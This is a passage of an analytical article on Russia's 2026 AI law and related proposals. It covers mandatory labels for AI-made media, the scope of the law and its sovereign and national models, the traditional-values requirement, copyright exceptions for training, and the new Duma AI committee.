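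The second came from a working group of the presidential council on civil legislation, which advises on changes to the Civil Code. Its draft amendments would require users of AI models to label images, sound and video. According to the technology news site CNews, which cites the newspaper Vedomosti, the state would set the label's format, but the draft did not yet define the liability for omitting it.

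The Communist bill makes the provider responsible for labeling. This is better than the approach in either the working group's draft or the bill rejected in June. The provider knows that its model made the image, so it doesn't need to detect anything and can add the label automatically before the user sees the result. A careless user who would never have added a label then shares the image with one already attached.

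Alexander Tokarenko, a member of an association of information security managers, said on Govorit Moskva on 18 August that he expected only law-abiding people to obey a labelling requirement. He thought a false sense of security was the worse danger, because viewers who get used to labels on synthetic videos may trust an unlabelled fake more. He allowed that labels might work if they were built into the AI itself.

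A fraudster can avoid even a built-in label by running a downloadable model on his own computer, using a foreign service that ignores Russian law or stripping the label from the file. The Communist bill would probably reduce casual deception a good deal more than organised fraud, although its sponsors hope to reduce crime as well.

Andrei Svintsov, deputy chairman of Boyarsky's committee, rejected compulsory labelling that August, though in April 2025 he had suggested that Russia begin regulating AI with mandatory labels. Govorit Moskva reported him as saying that almost everything online was already "infected" by neural networks and that even an ordinary photo filter counts as AI processing, so everything would end up with a label.

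His objection is strong against a broad definition such as the one in bill 1069302-8. It is weaker against the Communist bill, which covers only large foundation models and so would probably not apply to simple filters. But if that bill extends to text, as its general wording suggests, a letter whose commas a chatbot corrected might need the same label as one the chatbot wrote entirely, and people would soon stop noticing a label that appeared on both.

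Svintsov said that work was under way on the opposite approach, a label for material made without AI. Marina Kim, a first deputy chair of the committee, took up the idea on 23 August and compared such a label to one for vegetables grown without pesticides. Vesti also reports her as saying that AI once helped make only 20% of online content and now helps make up to 70%.

If most content does involve AI, labelling only the rest would require fewer labels. But under Kim's version, dishonest publishers would add false labels instead of leaving required ones off, so someone would have to verify the claims, much as inspectors certify organic farms. Svintsov's photo filter is a problem here too, because if phones improve every picture with AI, most photographs people take wouldn't qualify for the label.

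Svintsov and Kim gave their own opinions, which are not evidence that Boyarsky had given up on mandatory labels. He is not reported to have responded to the Communist bill or the working group's draft.

Neither proposal had become law by late November 2026. On 24 November Alexander Ivachev, another Communist deputy, told the news site Life.ru that Russia needed to require labels on AI-made photographs and videos.

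## The AI law of July 2026 and the new AI committee

The 2026 AI law mostly concerns which large AI models count as Russian and what the state offers developers who meet its conditions. Optional labelling is a small part of it. The Digital Ministry wrote the first draft, the government cut it heavily, and the Duma passed the result in two days. Boyarsky helped set that pace, but there is little sign that he shaped the text.

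### The draft of 18 March 2026

The ministry's draft would have applied to almost everyone who developed, deployed or used AI in Russia, with a general exception for defence and state security. The law firm BGP Litigation (2026), in *Закон об ИИ в России*, describes how it divided duties along a chain:

- **Developers** had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, model the likely risks and document how the model worked.
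- **Operators** of AI systems had to test whether someone could use them unlawfully, record incidents, and suspend a system at once if it threatened life, health, property or state security.
- **Owners of AI services** had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious, and restrict output that broke Russian law.
- **Users** had to follow the service's rules and leave its safeguards alone.

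Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for harm from defects they could have found with reasonable care. An operator who paid compensation could then have recovered the money from a developer who was at fault.

The draft would also have given people new rights. If a machine alone had rejected a loan application, the applicant could have demanded an explanation and a review involving a person. Companies would also have had to offer their service without AI in cases chosen by the government. BGP Litigation expected this to be expensive for firms that had already cut their human customer service.

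State bodies could have used only "trusted" models in their information systems and important infrastructure. To enter the register of trusted models, a model had to meet the security services' requirements, process data only in Russia and satisfy the quality standards of its sector.

### What the government cut

The presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, the draft had made originality a condition for protecting works created with AI, but the drafters later dropped that condition.

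Some businesses feared that the draft's limits on cross-border AI could lead to a complete ban on foreign models, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper. The government removed those limits. The newspaper also reported that proposals from businesses shifted the bill's focus from neural networks in general to large foundation models.

Denuo attributes the cuts to the council's criticism. That is plausible for copyright, but pressure from business probably better explains the removal of the cross-border limits.

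| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general, except defence and state security | Large foundation models with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Cross-border AI | Restrictions | No such restrictions |
| AI in state systems | Only models on the trusted register | No trusted register, but the government can reserve some uses for sovereign or national models |
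| Harm caused by AI | Liability divided along the chain | No liability rules |
| Decisions by AI alone | Right to an explanation and human review | No such right |
| Labels on synthetic sound and video | Mandatory | Optional |
| Start | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026, with some provisions from 1 March 2027 |

The cuts removed both costs for companies and protections for the public. The loan applicant still has some protection from the law on personal data. BGP Litigation notes that this law generally forbids decisions with legal consequences based only on automated processing of personal data, unless the person agrees in writing. The firm thought the March draft was weaker than this existing rule. But someone harmed by a chatbot's bad advice has to rely on general civil law, which doesn't specify how to divide the blame between the chatbot's developer and the company that deployed it.

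Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko supervised the work on the bill. In February 2025 he had ruled out regulating AI for two years, and the final text is much closer to that position than the March draft was. He told Vesti on 7 July that the bill contained "no restrictions, no bans" and was a framework for later rules. In his view, competition in AI is now more between countries than between companies, so the state has to establish which models are Russian before it can support them.

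### Two days in the Duma

The government submitted the bill on 25 June, and the Duma's Council circulated it to deputies the same day. The Duma passed it at first reading on 7 July and at the second and third readings on 8 July. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July, and Vesti reported Putin's signature on 26 July, citing the official portal for legal acts. Existing systems have a transition period until 1 September 2032, according to Denuo.

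Members of Boyarsky's committee had expected a slower process. On 9 June Anton Nemkin, who also coordinates United Russia's "Digital Russia" project, said that deputies hoped to begin considering a framework law before the end of the year, as reported in ПРАЙМ's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ могут рассмотреть до конца 2026 года* (2026). Two days later Alexander Yushchenko, a first deputy chair, told Govorit Moskva that round tables with experts and the industry would soon help to work out the rules. He wanted a law that was "reasonable, not prohibitive". The government's bill arrived two weeks after he spoke, so the committee's members were evidently not setting the timetable.

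Boyarsky was still cautious on 6 July, the day before the first reading. "We will try to consider it, but we never run ahead," he told journalists, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported, citing TASS. He added that if the house supported the bill the next day, it might go on to the next stages.

On 7 July he proposed holding the second reading of Russia's first general AI law the following day. Alexander Zhukov, the Duma's first deputy speaker, supported him and noted that deputies had the rest of 7 July to send in amendments, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

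The Duma could probably have allowed two more weeks for amendments and still finished before the recess, since it had plenary sessions planned for 22 and 23 July. The case for hurrying was that elections were due in September, and a bill left unfinished in July would have gone to a new Duma. Much of the argument with business had also taken place before the bill reached parliament.

Boyarsky's proposal also weakened his own committee by leaving less than a day for sorting amendments, the stage at which the committee could do most to change the details. That stage was also the time to press for the mandatory labels he had called for in 2025, if he still wanted them.

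Parlamentskaya Gazeta's 7 July account credits Boyarsky with the timetable and mentions no amendment from him or his committee. The main choices in the law can all be traced to the government. These include the focus on large models, the two classes of Russian model, the removal of liability and the switch to voluntary labels. Boyarsky may have influenced the text in private talks with the government, but the public evidence shows only that he helped pass it quickly.

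### Which AI the law covers

The Duma says the law introduces a basic definition of AI into Russian legislation, although the law on the Moscow experiment already contained one. Grigorenko thought definitions were essential for long-term rules and strategies, and said the bill also defined an AI "service" and an AI "developer".

The law regulates only large foundation models, so in practice the definition of that term matters more than the definition of AI. Denuo puts the threshold at 1 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. This is low for a text generator, and the firm notes that the models businesses currently use start at about 3 billion.

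The law does not cover specialised systems, including most computer vision and the programs that recommend products on a website. This avoids the problem with the broad definition of September 2025, which could have covered a shop's forecast of bread sales. But it also leaves out many systems that make important decisions about people, such as the small statistical models that banks often use for credit scoring.

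### Sovereign and national models

The March draft named sovereign and national models but set the same requirements for both, as BGP Litigation observed. The law separates them.

The developer of a **sovereign model** must be a company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens without a second nationality control more than half of the votes. It must do the work itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training and the model's initial coefficients. Rossiyskaya Gazeta adds that only domestic components are allowed.

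A **national model** also needs a Russian developer, but it can include foreign components, even another company's foundation model, if they come with an open-source licence.

Suppose a Moscow company downloads Qwen, an open Chinese model, and trains it further on Russian legal texts. Under the March draft, the result could not have qualified as a national or sovereign model, because every stage of development had to take place in Russia. Under the law, it could become a national model but not a sovereign one, since the company cannot reproduce the original training done in China. The change matters a good deal to Russian businesses, which, according to Denuo, often build on Qwen and DeepSeek.

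Anton Tkachev, another first deputy chair of Boyarsky's committee, called the arrangement "a good balancing position". He thought it let Russia use the best foreign technology while keeping its data secure. Both kinds of model must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. This protects the data but does not remove what a foreign developer trained into the model before a Russian company downloaded it.

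Developers of sovereign or national models can get state support and easier access to training data, including data from some government systems. They must secure the model, set rules for its use and document its limits. The government can decide where organisations may use only these models, and that restriction could become the most valuable benefit for developers.

This power also qualifies Grigorenko's claim that the law has no restrictions. Private firms can keep using foreign chatbots for now. But if the government reserves AI in hospitals for national models, for instance, hospitals using foreign ones will have to stop.

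### The duty to follow traditional values

Sovereign and national models must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law leaves the government to decide how to verify compliance.

A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, a strong family, mercy, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. It is hard to see how an inspector would test a model for the last of these, especially a model used mainly to write software.

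In June, before the government submitted the bill, Nemkin gave a reason for such a rule in an interview carried by ПРАЙМ. If someone asks a foreign model for a picture of a village house, he said, the result will probably look like an American farm. He argued that advertisements and other media then spread the image, and that such details gradually shape how children see the world. He wanted to protect young people from outside influence, above all from "unfriendly" states.

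His example describes a real weakness, since a model trained on few pictures of Russian villages will draw them badly. But a values check is a much wider power than the problem requires. More Russian pictures in the training data would correct the weakness, and the law already makes such data easier to obtain.

The check could also become a form of censorship. Losing the status could mean losing state customers, so a developer who doesn't know what the inspectors will object to has good reason to make the model refuse questions about the war in Ukraine, Soviet repression or same-sex couples, even where an answer would be legal.

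Grigorenko's reply that the law contains no bans doesn't address this concern. A company can avoid the check by not applying for either status, but that choice becomes less practical the more uses the government reserves for approved models. The March draft was harsher in one respect, because it would have made every AI service restrict output that broke Russian law.

### Training on other people's work

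The law lets developers copy protected works temporarily to train sovereign or national models. Denuo explains that the developer must have obtained its copy lawfully, or the work must be publicly available without technical barriers. The law does not provide for payment, so the firm assumes that this use will be free.

Authors can refuse by technical means, such as a tag in a web page's code that marks the page as off limits to automated programs. Grigorenko's office said this option followed discussions with business.

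The arrangement leaves it to authors to object. A novelist who publishes chapters on her own site has to know about the tag and add it. If a reader reposts the chapters elsewhere without the tag, a developer might argue that they were publicly available. Valery Sidorenko, a member of the Digital Ministry's public council, was broadly satisfied with the law but suggested a filter to bar training on data that became available through a leak, unlawful publication or a breach of confidentiality.

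Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chaired the Duma's committee on state-building and legislation, warned that other rules had to be brought into line before September so that authors did not suffer (Rossiyskaya Gazeta). On 11 July, three days after the vote, Vesti reported that the Duma planned more work on copyright in the law.

### Is a framework enough?

Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on banking technology, objected in Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the law declares a risk-based approach but does not sort risks into categories or explain how to deal with them. He also objected that it does not settle whether the user, the company that deployed the model or its developer pays when a model generates a false answer that causes damage. He wanted bank customers to be able to demand that a person review an automated credit score.

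Nemkin replied that deputies had "deliberately" not overloaded the law with excessive rules and industry-specific details, because Russia must not lose the global technology race. Volodin similarly said that the government would fill in the rules through by-laws so as not to lose time.

This defence works well for technical matters such as security standards, which the government may have to revise every year. It is less convincing for liability, because companies need to know who bears a loss before they sign a contract, and the answer should not change with each new model. The March draft had included liability rules, so the government knew about the gap when it removed them.

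By-laws also receive less public scrutiny than a bill that goes through three readings, although this bill received little scrutiny either. Volodin promised that the Duma would keep control and return to the main provisions by the end of the year. By then, Boyarsky's committee was no longer responsible for AI.

### The new committee under Sidyakin

On 30 September 2026 the newly elected Duma created a Committee on Digital Development and Artificial Intelligence, one of its 34 committees. Alexander Sidyakin of United Russia chairs it. The committee covers AI, digital platforms, online marketplaces and unmanned systems.

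Boyarsky welcomed the change in an interview published on 11 October. He called developing, supporting and introducing AI a large task for the state and thought it right for a separate committee to handle the legislation. His own committee would keep communications, the media and personal data. He expected some overlap, because AI "penetrates all spheres", but was confident that the two committees would work well together, as Kondratyeva reported.

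Boyarsky depends on the majority party for his position as chair and was unlikely to criticise its decision in public, so the interview doesn't show whether he had wanted his committee to keep AI. His argument is still reasonable, because a committee that also handles the media and mobile networks has limited time for the many rules that the 2026 law left unwritten.

The overlap he mentioned could be considerable. The new law does not relax the rules on personal data, so a developer who trains a model on public social media pages still needs a legal basis for using the names and photographs on them. If developers ask the Duma for an exception, the request would presumably go to Boyarsky's committee, even though the purpose is to train AI. A bill on deepfakes could also concern both committees, since it might cover AI models, social networks and news sites.

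### Boyarsky at the BRICS forum

Boyarsky spoke about AI again on 26 October in New Delhi, at a parliamentary forum of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. He told journalists that countries develop AI differently because they differ in investment, energy and human potential. But he said they face the same challenge of keeping AI from replacing critical thinking, creative skills and the desire of new generations to develop fully (State Duma).

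In Vesti's version, he spoke of "our children" and the danger that AI would replace their own intelligence. Vesti also reports him saying that his work includes digital sovereignty and the development of AI. He evidently still saw AI as part of his work almost four weeks after the Duma had given the subject to Sidyakin's committee.

Boyarsky's emphasis had changed since December 2025, when he ranked AI's military power far above the "toys" that ordinary people use. He now warned foreign colleagues about pupils using one of those toys, a chatbot, to write their essays.

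He also called the new law's requirement that sovereign and national models conform to traditional Russian values "a very important guideline" and wanted other BRICS countries to consider it too. At the same forum, Volodin proposed a BRICS council of AI experts to exchange legislative practice, where such ideas could be discussed regularly.

Boyarsky presumably meant that each country should apply its own values, since Brazil and India have no reason to adopt Russia's. But such a rule would do little about the danger he had just described, because it governs only what a model may express. A chatbot that complied with it could still write a pupil's essay for her. Rules on homework and examinations, or chatbots designed to ask pupils questions before giving them answers, would address his concern more directly.
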